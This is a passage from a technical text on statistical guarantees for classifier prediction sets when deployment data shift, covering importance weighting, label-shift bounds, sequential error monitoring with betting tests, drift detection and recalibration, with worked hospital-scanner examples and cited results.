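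Colombo's experiment also used only about eight neighbours per image. With so few, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.006 even if every image had exactly 95% coverage. The estimated variance of 0.007 is therefore weak evidence about how much coverage varies. A developer who suspects a problem in a particular group would learn more from 59 labelled cases from that group.

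## When deployment data differ from calibration data

A hospital may calibrate its tissue classifier on last year's images and then buy a new scanner or start receiving patients from another region. The guarantee then no longer applies, but the developer can sometimes extend it to the new population. This requires information about how the two populations differ, which the calibration set alone does not contain.

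The information usually takes the form of importance weights. The weight of a case is how many times as common such cases are in deployment as in the calibration data. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not, so a case's weight depends only on its input. For example, a developer may calibrate a car's detector on day and night scenes, but the car may then drive only at night. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so the weight depends only on the label. For example, an epidemic can make a disease more common without changing its symptoms.

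### Calibrating with known weights

Suppose an older scanner produced 10% of the calibration images and will produce 40% of the images in deployment. Its images have a weight of 40/10, or 4, and all others have a weight of 60/90, or about 0.67. The largest weight, B, is 4.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, describe two ways to calibrate in this situation. The simpler one uses only B. No kind of miss is more than B times as common in deployment as in the calibration population, so

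error in deployment ≤ B × error in the calibration population

The developer therefore applies the binomial rule at an error level of ε/B. With 1,000 images and ε = δ = 5%, this level is 1.25%, and the rule permits 6 misses instead of 38. It treats every miss as if it came from the older scanner. If that scanner's images are no harder than the others, the average error in deployment is 0.7%, and the prediction sets are much larger than necessary.

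Their main method is rejection sampling, which turns the calibration set into a smaller sample from the deployment population. The developer keeps each case with probability weight/B. In the example, all 100 images from the older scanner stay, along with about one in six of the other 900. Of the 250 or so that remain, 40% come from the older scanner, as in deployment. These images are independent draws from the deployment population, so the binomial rule applies unchanged. For 250 images, the rule also permits 6 misses, which is a rate of 2.4%, whereas 6 in 1,000 is 0.6%.

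Rejection sampling keeps an average of n/B of the n calibration cases, so the amount of labelled data needed grows in proportion to B. When ε and δ are both 5%, at least 59 cases must remain, which requires about 236 calibration cases if B is 4 and about 1,240 if B is 21.

Because the cases are chosen at random, two analysts with the same data and weights can get different prediction sets. The failure probability δ accounts for only one random selection. A developer who repeated the selection and kept the smallest sets would need to divide δ among the attempts, as when choosing between models.

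### Keeping every case and weighting it

Rejection sampling discards most of the calibration data if only a few cases have large weights. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives the example of a group that grows from 0.05% of the calibration population to about 1% of the deployment population, while everything else stays in proportion. Cases in the group have weight 21 and all others have weight 0.99. Rejection sampling then keeps only one calibration case in 21, although the group makes up only about 1% of deployment cases.

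Pournaderi instead analyses the weighted quantile, the threshold that conformal prediction uses under covariate shift. The developer keeps all the cases and sets the threshold so that the true answers below it carry at most a share ε − γ of the total weight, where γ is a safety margin. Pournaderi derives a value of γ that gives the weighted quantile a PAC guarantee. Without the margin, the true error exceeded ε for about half of the calibration sets in his simulations, as with the ordinary conformal threshold.

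The proof follows the one for the binomial rule, with q now the cut-off for the hardest ε of the deployment population. If the threshold lies above q, the calibration cases below q carry a share of at most ε − γ of the weight, although we would expect them to carry a share of about ε. A standard inequality for sums of independent quantities limits the probability of such a large shortfall. In large samples, the margin is roughly

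γ ≈ √( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ), where σ² = ε²K + (1 − 2ε)εT

K is the average weight over all deployment cases, and T is the average weight over the fraction ε of deployment cases with the largest weights. T has the greater effect because the sets may miss a fraction ε of cases, and the estimate is least certain if those are the cases with the largest weights. In the example, ε is 5%, and the group makes up only about one of those five percentage points. Cases with a weight of 0.99 make up the rest, so T is 5.2, even though B is 21. The largest weight affects only smaller terms of the full formula.

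With 2,000 calibration cases and ε and δ both at 5%, the full formula gives a margin of 2.8 percentage points, so the missed answers may carry at most 2.2% of the weight. Rejection sampling keeps about 95 of those cases and allows one miss, or 1.1%. With 20,000 calibration cases, the limits rise to 4.1% for the full formula and 3.8% for rejection sampling.

Some loss of precision is unavoidable. Pournaderi proves that for any method that sets a single threshold, some score distribution makes the error rate deviate from ε by an amount proportional to √(Kε(1 − ε)/n). K is 1.2 in the example, so this deviation is much smaller than the value of B would imply. It is not known whether another method could avoid the dependence on T.

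### When each method gives smaller sets

Pournaderi compares the main terms of the two margins and finds that the weighted quantile needs a smaller margin than rejection sampling if T is below about 0.45B at δ = 5%, or 0.59B at δ = 1%. Both thresholds are well below B because the inequality behind the weighted quantile is looser than the exact binomial calculation that rejection sampling uses.

If the weight rises smoothly across the population, large weights are common, T is close to B and rejection sampling does better than the weighted quantile with a margin. Pournaderi simulated such a shift with B at 4.1, T at 4.0 and 2,000 calibration cases. The weighted quantile without a margin, which has no PAC guarantee, gave the narrowest prediction intervals. Intervals from rejection sampling were 9.6% wider, and those from the weighted quantile with a margin were 13.1% wider.

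The weighted quantile does better when large weights are rare, but the developer can reduce this advantage by capping the weights. In the small-group example, a cap of 1 treats the group almost as if it had not grown. This changes any error rate by at most one percentage point, so the developer calibrates at 4% instead of 5% and keeps nearly every case. The table gives the extra interval width for this example at ε = δ = 5%. The weighted quantile here uses a sharper inequality that reduces its margin by about a tenth.

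| Calibration cases | Level ε/B | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling, capped | Weighted quantile | Weighted quantile, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.1% | 36.8% | 11.8% | 19.2% | 13.5% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 18.4% | 9.3% | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| 20,000 | 81.8% | 7.8% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Capped rejection sampling is slightly better for small samples. With 20,000 cases, the one point lost by capping outweighs the benefit, and the weighted quantile gives the narrowest intervals. Calibrating at ε/B nearly doubles the interval width at every sample size, so its only advantage is that it doesn't require individual weights.

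Coverage also varies more between calibration sets with uncapped rejection sampling than with the capped weighted quantile. In a similar simulation, where the group grew to about 2% of cases, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets of 2,000 cases was 1.35 percentage points with rejection sampling and 0.36 with the weighted quantile.

Pournaderi also tested the methods on four public datasets by resampling them with artificial weights, with ε at 10%. When B was between 7 and 58, capped rejection sampling gave the narrowest intervals on all four, with 7.5% to 51% extra width. Reducing B to 4 lowered the extra width to between 4.5% and 32%. The 32% came from the smallest dataset, which had 500 calibration cases.

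### Estimating the weights of inputs

A developer rarely knows the weights. Under covariate shift, unlabelled inputs from deployment are enough to estimate them. The usual approach is to train a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the two samples are equally large and g is the estimated probability that an input came from the calibration population, the estimated weight is

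1/g − 1

An input that is three times as likely to come from deployment has g = 1/4 and a weight of 3.

These estimates can be poor, so Park and colleagues use them only to sort inputs into ten bins. They count how many calibration and deployment inputs fall into each bin and compute Clopper-Pearson limits for both shares. From these they get a lower and an upper limit for the bin's weight. For example, a bin with 1,000 of 10,000 calibration inputs and 2,000 of 10,000 deployment inputs has an estimated weight of 2. If the limits for all ten bins must hold together with a probability of at least 97.5%, this bin's limits are about 1.7 and 2.4.

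For each candidate threshold, the algorithm then assumes the least favourable weights. It sets the weight to its upper limit for every calibration case that the threshold misses, and to its lower limit for every other case. The total failure probability is the sum of one part for the weights and one for the threshold.

This is a PAC guarantee only if the weight is nearly constant within each bin. Park and colleagues express this condition as a smoothness constant, which the user must supply. The number of bins needed to guarantee it in general grows exponentially with the number of input features, and their networks use 2,048. They therefore set the constant to 0.001 and rely on the second classifier to group inputs of similar weight.

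Every method needs some assumption of this kind. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves that a method with a finite-sample PAC guarantee for every possible covariate shift must include almost any answer with probability at least 1 − ε − δ. If the tolerances ε and δ are both 5%, almost every number would be in the prediction set at least 90% of the time.

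Qiu and colleagues therefore settle for an asymptotic guarantee, whose failure probability approaches δ as the sample grows. Their method combines an estimate of the weights with an estimate of how the error rate depends on the input, and its accuracy depends on the product of the two estimates' errors. In one example, they use labelled data from urban and rural communities in South Africa to predict HIV risk in communities on the edges of cities.

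### What wrong weights do

Suppose the developer expects the older scanner to produce 20% of deployment images, but it produces 40%. If all the misses occur on that scanner, a 5% error rate under the expected mix means the classifier misses 25% of that scanner's images. The actual error rate is then 40% × 25% = 10%. But if both kinds of scanner have the same error rate, the wrong weight doesn't change the overall error rate.

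Pournaderi shows that with estimated weights, the guarantee holds at level ε + Δ, where Δ is the largest error, across all thresholds, that the wrong weights cause in the estimated share of deployment scores below a threshold. Weight errors unrelated to the scores do not contribute to Δ. In a simulation with 250 inputs from each population, weights from a logistic regression misplaced about 5.8% of the deployment population, but Δ was only about 0.3 percentage points. But the developer cannot compute Δ, because it depends on the true weights.

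Bad weight estimates can also make the prediction sets useless. In the same simulation, a kernel method, which estimates densities from nearby points, produced a maximum weight of 36, although the true maximum was 4.1. The margin rose to 20 percentage points, twice the permitted error of 10%, so the sets had to include every possible answer.

Park and colleagues measured the effect of weight estimates on DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as sketches and infographics. They calibrated on 50,000 images of all styles and tested on one style at a time. They also calibrated on 20,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on digitally distorted ones. They set ε to 10% and δ to one in 100,000. Each table entry gives the average error over 100 trials, followed by the average set size.

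| Test images | No correction | Level ε/B | Rejection sampling, single estimates | Rejection sampling, weight limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six styles | 9.4%; 10.5 | 9.3%; 10.7 | 9.4%; 10.6 | 7.0%; 17.0 |
| Quick drawings | 6.9%; 5.9 | 2.1%; 23.8 | 8.8%; 4.3 | 6.7%; 6.1 |
| Sketches | 14.2%; 13.1 | 2.0%; 141.7 | 9.7%; 28.2 | 7.8%; 40.3 |
| Infographics | 36.3%; 36.4 | 0%; 345 | 8.5%; 202.6 | 7.8%; 216.4 |
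| Distorted photographs | 12.7%; 9.3 | 0%; 1,000 | 0%; 1,000 | 6.1%; 35.8 |

According to Park and colleagues, only the level ε/B and the weight limits kept the error within 10% on every shift. A version that used the bins but ignored their sampling error had an average error 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points above 10% on sketches, paintings and infographics. But allowing for sampling error made the sets about 60% larger where the population had not changed.

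For infographics, the prediction sets had to include an average of 216 of the 345 labels, because the classifier's top guess was wrong for 71% of the images. For distorted photographs, using single estimates produced sets with all 1,000 labels. A likely reason is that a few extreme estimates made B so large that rejection sampling kept almost no cases.

### Changes in class frequencies

Under label shift, the developer needs only one weight per class, because every calibration case has a known label. The deployment data have no labels, but the developer can use the classifier's predictions on them to help estimate the class frequencies.

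Suppose 10% of calibration images show tumours, and the classifier labels 80% of tumour images and 10% of healthy images as "tumour". If it labels 31% of deployment images as "tumour", the true share π of deployment images with tumours satisfies 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.31. This gives π = 30%, so tumour images have a weight of 30/10 = 3 and healthy images a weight of 70/90 ≈ 0.78.

For K classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations:

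C w = q

The confusion matrix C contains the share of calibration cases with each combination of predicted and true class. The vector q contains the share of deployment cases with each predicted class, and w contains the unknown weights. The equations have a unique solution only if C is invertible, which requires a classifier that separates the classes to some extent. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the 31% shifts the estimated tumour share by 1.4 points. If the classifier labelled only 20% of tumours as "tumour", the same error would shift the estimate by 10 points.

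*From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) shows that ignoring errors in estimated weights can leave coverage too low. With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases, weighted conformal prediction often had coverage well below its 90% target, although the estimated weights were right on average.

Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, give a PAC method that allows for errors in the estimates of C and q. They compute Clopper-Pearson limits for every entry of C and q, which makes 110 pairs of limits for ten classes, and divide the failure probability among these pairs. They then solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, carrying the lower and upper limits through each step to get a pair of limits for each weight. They use these limits for rejection sampling, as under covariate shift. Because the labels define the groups, the method needs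 no smoothness constant.

Elimination makes the limits wider than necessary. An entry of C can appear in several steps, and the calculation may assume its lowest value in one step and its highest in another. In September 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the elimination with inequalities. They keep every set of non-negative weights that satisfies

C_upper w ≥ q_lower and C_lower w ≤ q_upper

These are exactly the weights that some matrix and vector within the limits could produce. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds each weight's smallest and largest possible values. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting intervals are never wider than those from elimination.

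If every entry in the tumour example is uncertain by one percentage point in each direction, the two calculations give these limits:

| Class | True weight | Elimination | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 3 | 2.36–3.81 | 2.39–3.78 |
| Healthy | 0.78 | 0.67–0.88 | 0.69–0.85 |

Li and colleagues report shorter intervals and smaller prediction sets on text, images and a set of driving photographs. Their limits are the tightest possible only for given limits on the individual entries. Requiring the shares to add up to 100% could tighten their limits further, but would make the problem nonlinear.

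Class-wise thresholds need no importance weights, but for nine tissue types at ε = δ = 5% they require at least 102 labelled cases per class, or 918 in total. Rejection sampling with known weights and B = 3 requires about 177 in total, but its guarantee holds only for the class mix used to compute the weights.

### Guarantees for every population within a set distance

If the weights are unknown, the developer can specify how far the deployment population may differ from the calibration population and require the guarantee to hold for every population within that distance. Researchers call this set of populations a ball and the distance its radius. Qiu and colleagues credit Cauchois and colleagues with a conformal method of this kind.

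For PAC sets, the developer can apply the binomial rule at a stricter level ε′, low enough that the error stays within ε for every distribution in the ball. The value of ε′ depends on how the developer measures distance between distributions.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event in two populations. If the deployment population is within a radius r of the calibration population, the miss rate can be at most r higher in deployment. Calibrating to ε′ = ε − r therefore keeps the deployment error at or below ε with the same confidence, 1 − δ. With ε = δ = 5%, 1,000 calibration cases and a radius of 2 percentage points, the number of permitted misses falls from 38 to 20.

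The chi-squared distance is the average weight over deployment cases minus one, or K − 1 in Pournaderi's notation. An error of p in the calibration population can then rise to at most

p + √( (K − 1) p(1 − p) )

A third option is to limit the largest weight to B. This gives ε′ = ε/B, so the guarantee of Park and colleagues' simpler method already holds for every population in which no kind of labelled case is more than B times as common as in the calibration data.

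The choice of distance makes a large difference. The table applies all three distances to the group in Pournaderi's paper that grows from 0.05% to 1%, with ε and δ both set to 5%.

| Distance | Radius needed | Level ε′ | Smallest calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 4.0% | 74 |
| Chi-squared | 0.2 | 0.86% | 346 |
| Largest weight | 21 | 0.24% | 1,257 |

Total variation suits this example because the change affects only 1% of cases. With 2,000 cases in Pournaderi's simulation, calibrating at 4% gave intervals 11.7% wider than the baseline, about as good as the best weighted method. With 20,000 cases, the extra width was 7.2%, compared with 4.8% for the weighted quantile, because more data cannot remove the fixed allowance of one percentage point. In his simulation of a shift in the mean of a normal distribution, the total variation distance was 38 percentage points,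 so no valid calibration level remained.

Some balls limit how far individual inputs can move. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) assumes that the images of each class move at most a distance ρ in pixel space. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, lowering the threshold by Lρ protects coverage, as it does against adversarial inputs. The paper treats ρ as known in advance, for instance from the physical limits of a sensor.

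Unlabelled deployment data can show that a radius is too small, but not that it is large enough. If the share of images that the classifier labels "tumour" rises by six percentage points, the total variation distance between calibration and deployment data must be at least 0.06, apart from sampling error. If no such share changes, the distance can still be large, because it depends on inputs and labels together, and two populations can have identical images but different labels. Even a limit on the change in the inputs alone is hard to verify, since a rare group may have grown too little to show up in the sample. The developer must justify the radius from knowledge of the setting or check a labelled sample of deployment data.

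### Cases absent from the calibration data

All methods based on weights assume that every kind of case in deployment could also have appeared in the calibration set. Suppose a new scanner produces 8% of deployment images and none of the calibration images. Its images have an infinite weight, and rejection sampling cannot select any of them from the calibration set. The classifier could miss the true type in every image from that scanner, as in the example of one hospital drawn at random.

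Estimated weights can hide the fact that a kind of deployment image is missing from the calibration data. Park and colleagues choose bins that each contain an equal share of calibration inputs. Suppose there are ten bins and a new scanner produces 8% of deployment images. If those images all fall into one bin and the other deployment images are spread evenly, that bin contains 10% of calibration images and 17.2% of deployment images. Its estimated weight is 1.7, which looks harmless. Rejection sampling then keeps more of the calibration images in that bin, although they may be uninformative about the new scanner's images. The smoothness condition rules this situation out, but it is impossible to tell from the bin counts that the condition has failed.

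The distorted photographs posed a similar problem, because the calibration set contained none. Park and colleagues trained the network so that its internal features looked alike for distorted and undistorted photographs, then estimated the weights from these features. The measured error stayed below 10%. But the guarantee holds only if photographs with the same features have the same label probabilities whether or not they are distorted, and the training doesn't ensure this.

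### A changed relation between input and label

Suppose a laboratory redefines a tissue type, so that 10% of images get a new label. The images are the same, so every weight is 1 and no test on unlabelled images can detect the change. If the sets contain the old labels of these images but not the new ones, an error rate of 5% can rise to 15%.

Siahkali and colleagues studied a less extreme case. They altered the appearance of test images and added noise, which changed the images within each class but kept the class frequencies the same. Such changes may alter the probability that an image with a given appearance belongs to each class, so reweighting the calibration images does not generally restore coverage. The classifiers used handwritten digits from MNIST or photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. The target was 80% marginal coverage, without a PAC guarantee,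 and the results are averages over five runs.

| Test images | Calibrated on clean labelled images | Calibrated on the classifier's guesses | Guesses partly replaced by random labels | Calibrated on noisy labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mild noise | 72.1% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| MNIST, strong noise | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, mild noise | 75.9% | 70.0% | 90.1% | 80.2% |
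| CIFAR-10, strong noise | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100, strong noise | 56.0% | 26.4% | 86.1% | 79.7% |

Unlabelled noisy images can be used for calibration by treating the classifier's top answer for each image as the true label. The threshold is then too strict, because this method counts wrong answers as correct. The prediction sets contained about 0.8 labels on average regardless of how strong the noise was, and with this score their coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy.

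Siahkali and colleagues improved on this by replacing the guess with a random label whenever the classifier was uncertain, which makes it easier for a label to enter the set. They prove that coverage is never lower than with the guesses alone, but the method doesn't guarantee the target coverage. Coverage was still far too low on MNIST with strong noise. On CIFAR-100 with mild noise, it was 93.1% with 15.2 labels per set, compared with 5.8 labels per set when calibrating on true labels.

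Coverage stayed close to 80% at every noise level only with labelled noisy images. On MNIST, the prediction sets then contained an average of 5.5 of the ten digits under strong noise and 0.8 under mild noise.

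## Detecting and repairing a broken guarantee in operation

If a hospital's new scanner produces noisier images, the coverage of its prediction sets can fall while the sets stay small, so their size may not reveal the problem. To detect it, the hospital has to test for a change in the data while the classifier is in use.

Continuous monitoring needs a test that stays valid however often the operator checks the results. An operator might label some recent cases every week and test whether the classifier misses more than 5% of true types. If each weekly test uses fresh labels and has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, even if nothing changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a similar mistake in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They recomputed an ordinary 90% confidence limit as data arrived,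 and before long it had failed at least once in more than 10% of runs.

### Betting against the order of the data

A gambler can test exchangeability by betting against it. Each new case gets a conformal p-value from the rank of its score among all the scores so far. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each next p-value at fair odds can't expect to gain.

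One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.02 raises the wealth by 48%, a p-value of 0.9 lowers it by 40%, and the average multiplier is 1. This wealth is called an exchangeability martingale, or conformal test martingale. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, since otherwise a gambler who stopped at 20 would make a profit on average. So an operator who raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

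*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) splits the starting wealth equally between three accounts, one for betting on small p-values, one for betting on large p-values and one that is not used for betting. In one experiment, the martingales began to rise sharply soon after the data changed and reached about 10⁷⁰. The paper suggests retraining the model when a martingale passes a chosen level.

Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a test reacts to any departure from i.i.d. data, harmful or not, and that its result depends heavily on the choice of score. *Retrain or not retrain* reports that its martingales grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most, so using a score from the deployed model may partly address the objection. Dependence between cases, such as successive video frames, can also trigger an alarm even if the error rate never changes.

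### A bet on the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should mean the model has become meaningfully worse. Their method computes an upper limit on the error rate before deployment and a lower limit on the average error since deployment, which it updates as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit holds at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. The deployment cases must be independent, but their distribution may keep changing.

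For prediction sets, the calculation can be simpler, because each labelled case is either a hit or a miss and the operator has already chosen the permitted error level. Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945 then becomes a bet. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the operator multiplies the wealth by 0.10/0.05 = 2 after a miss and by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947 after a hit. At an error rate of 5% the average multiplier is exactly 1, and at lower error rates it is below 1. At an error rate of 10%, the logarithm of the wealth grows per labelled case by an average of

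0.1 ln 2 + 0.9 ln 0.947 ≈ 0.0207

The alarm level of 20 has a natural logarithm of 3.0, so reaching it takes about 3.0/0.0207 = 145 cases. The final miss usually pushes the wealth above 20, which raises the average to about 160 cases. About one run in ten takes more than 300. The table gives the average for other error rates, with the bet adjusted to each.

| Error rate after the change | Labelled cases before the alarm |
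|---|---|
| 6% | 3,100 |
| 7.5% | 550 |
| 10% | 160 |
| 20% | 25 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises more. A bet designed for a 10% error rate tends to lose money when the true rate is below about 7.2%. An operator who doesn't know how large the rise will be therefore needs a method that adapts its bets, such as those Podkopaev and Ramdas use.

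Suppose the hospital sees 100 patients a day and labels five of them, chosen at random. Collecting 160 labels takes 32 days. By then its prediction sets have missed the true type for about 320 patients, twice as many as a 5% error rate would allow.

An alarm shows that the error rate is above 5%, but not why. The calibration set may have been one of the unlucky 5%, with no change since. The bet also assumes that each case has at most a 5% chance of a miss given all earlier cases, so a run of misses from one badly stained batch can trigger it. Detecting a rise above the earlier error rate, rather than above 5%, takes more labels. If the only evidence about the earlier rate is 50 misses in 1,000 cases, its upper confidence limit is about 6.5%, and detecting a rise to 10% takes roughly 450 labels.

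### A change that comes late

The average of 160 cases assumes that the error rate is already 10% when the test begins. While the classifier works well, the bettor's wealth shrinks, which delays a later alarm. After 1,000 labelled cases at a true error rate of 3.9%, which is typical after calibration on 1,000 cases, it takes about 1,400 cases at 10% to reach the alarm level. A test of the average error since deployment is slow for the same reason. After 10,000 cases at 3.9%, the error rate must stay at 10% for another 2,200 before the average even passes 5%.

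To avoid this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising the alarm when the wealth in any test reaches 1/δ. A false alarm will then happen eventually, but only after at least 1/δ cases on average. To make that average at least 10,000 labelled cases, the wealth has to reach 10,000 instead of 20. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% then takes at most about 460 labels on average, whenever the change comes.

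For this bet, restarting at every case gives the CUSUM test, which dates from 1954. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticises CUSUM for its strong assumptions about the data before and after a change. But when the data are independent hits and misses, the test needs only the error rates before and after the change.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their monitor on prediction sets for CIFAR-10 photographs. They had calibrated the sets to miss at most 10% of true labels with 95% confidence, and tolerated a further five percentage points. When they added three strengths of fog to the photographs, only the densest consistently reduced coverage by more than this tolerance. In another experiment, they altered handwritten digits by blurring them, drawing zigzag lines over them or shifting them sideways. Only the shift consistently harmed the classifier, although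 to a person it looks like the mildest change.

### Drift tests during the COVID-19 pandemic

An operator without labels can still test for drift by comparing recent inputs with older ones. These tests can't detect a change in the labels alone, such as the redefined tissue type, and they also flag harmless changes.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied this with business orders from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model filled in eight fields of the orders, such as the payment terms or the plant that would supply an item. Lee trained it on orders from before February 2020, calibrated conformal prediction sets on half of the orders from February to July 2020, and tested them on later orders. The target was 90% marginal coverage. Each calibration set had at least 35,000 orders, so sampling error was negligible. The table gives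 the average coverage over 50 training runs.

| Field to predict | Possible answers | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms, whole order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Delivery terms, single item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
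| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |

Lee ran three standard drift tests. One measures the distance between two samples, one trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the population stability index compares how the samples spread over a set of bins. All three indicated drift on all eight tasks, but the strength of the drift barely correlated with the loss of coverage (at most 0.19). Lee counted any stability index above 0.002 as drift. The conventional cut-off is 0.1, so that index might have raised fewer alarms in practice.

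Many inputs were identifiers, such as customer and product numbers. New ones appear all the time, so the tests would probably have reported drift in an ordinary year too. When Lee repeated the experiment with orders from 2018 and 2019, coverage fell by no more than two percentage points on any task.

A test that uses only the inputs also doesn't account for the model, and the loss of coverage depended heavily on the model. For shipping conditions, coverage fell by 71.6 percentage points with Lee's main model but by only 1.1 with another model of the same general type. Retraining the same model with a different random seed could also change the outcome. For the shipping point, average coverage was 72.7% but the median was 89.9%, because coverage fell sharply in a few runs but not in most.

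Lee proposes the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important input as a warning sign that developers can compute before deployment. Across the eight tasks, this share had a correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. The evidence is still thin, because the proposed 40% cut-off comes from the same eight tasks and the correlation was only 0.30 for random forests, another common type of model.

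Monitoring the model's confidence would have been misleading. On the three tasks with the worst coverage, the model became more confident after July 2020, and its prediction sets shrank.

A small number of labels would have revealed these failures. Suppose the operator bets against an error rate of 10%, using a bet designed for a true rate of 50%. Each miss then multiplies the wealth by five, so two misses in a row raise it to 25, past the alarm level. For payment terms, about three in four runs of this test would have raised the alarm after two labelled orders. For the plant, where the error rate rose only to 18.6%, detection would have taken about 95 labels with a bet designed for that rate.

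### Labels that are late, scarce or selected

A delay in labelling postpones the alarm by the same amount. If each diagnosis takes 30 days to confirm, the hospital in the earlier example learns of a rise to 10% after about 62 days instead of 32.

*Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) discusses the same problem in forecasting, where the label is the true value and arrives only when the forecast period ends. By then the conditions may have changed again, so a model that adapts strongly to late labels can adapt to conditions that no longer exist. The paper's method uses recent inputs as an early signal and corrects the original forecast cautiously. However, its error bound includes a term for changes in the relation between input and label, and nobody can estimate that term without labels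 from the new conditions.

When labels are scarce, a second model can supply provisional ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few true labels to correct for that model's mistakes. Suppose the classifier's error rate on a large unlabelled sample is 6% when measured against the provisional labels. On a small labelled sample, its error rate is 5% against the provisional labels and 9% against the true ones. The estimated error rate is then 6% + (9% − 5%) = 10%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, although a poor model makes it less precise.

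In a test on gradually noisier photographs, Zhang and colleagues gave their monitor one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed its limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at step 800. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The test permitted a false alarm probability of 25%, and a lower probability would lengthen the delays.

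The choice of cases to label can also hide a failure. If a hospital confirms the diagnosis only for patients whose prediction set contains a cancer type, it never counts cancers in patients whose sets contain none, and the measured error can stay low while the classifier misses more and more cancers. To avoid this, the hospital can have a pathologist read a random sample of all images.

### Recalibrating on new labels

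After an alarm, the most direct repair is to label new cases and apply the binomial rule again. This restores the full PAC guarantee for the population the new cases came from. At ε = δ = 5%, the repair requires at least 59 independent cases, which takes 12 days at five labels a day. Until then, the classifier has no guarantee unless it returns every possible answer.

The new calibration set should not include the cases that triggered the alarm, because the test stopped just after an unusual number of misses and those cases are not an ordinary random sample. The guarantee also assumes that the change is over. If the population is still drifting, the new calibration set reflects a mixture of recent conditions, not next month's.

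If each recalibration uses δ = 5%, up to one in 20 is expected to fail. The operator can keep the chance of ever having a failure to at most 5% by giving recalibration number i a failure probability of 5% × 6/(π²i²), because these values add up to 5%. The tenth recalibration then needs at least 158 cases instead of 59.

Recalibration does not improve the model, so the new sets may be too large to use. Retraining can help, but the retrained model needs its own calibration set. In Lee's study, retraining every quarter raised coverage by 18.9 percentage points for shipping conditions, but only from 0% to 2.2% for the sales group.

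Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, recalibrate without new labels. They show that sets calibrated for 90% coverage on ordinary photographs covered only 64% of sketches of the same objects, and that two methods with smaller sets covered only 38%. To correct this, they find the confidence level that 10% of the new images fall below, then measure what fraction of the old images fall below it. If that fraction is 3%, they recalibrate on the old labelled images with an error level of 3%. They make a second estimate in the opposite direction, from the old images to the new ones, and use the smaller of the two.

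This almost closed the gap on several natural changes, but Yilmaz and Heckel stress that methods cannot in general guarantee coverage from unlabelled data. Their method relies on the model becoming less confident when it becomes less accurate. On the three worst tasks in Lee's study the model became more confident, so the method would probably have made the sets even smaller.

### A small labelled audit

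Recalibrating with a single threshold can still leave the errors concentrated in the cases that changed. To find those cases, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, train an audit model on part of the new labelled sample to predict whether the old classifier's top answer is correct. They calibrate the prediction sets on the rest. The audit model has an easier task than a new classifier would, so it needs fewer labels.

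They use the audit model in two ways. The first replaces the old classifier's scores. Suppose there are two possible answers, the classifier chooses "tumour", and the audit model gives that choice a 70% chance of being correct. Then "tumour" scores 0.7 and "healthy" scores 0.3. The new scores still give the usual marginal guarantee for the new population, or a PAC guarantee if the binomial rule sets the threshold. The second keeps the old scores but guarantees marginal coverage separately for cases that the audit model rates as reliable and cases that it rates as unreliable.

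The separate guarantee applies to the groups as the audit model draws them. For the groups that are truly reliable or unreliable, Zhou and colleagues prove a weaker bound, in which the guaranteed coverage falls by

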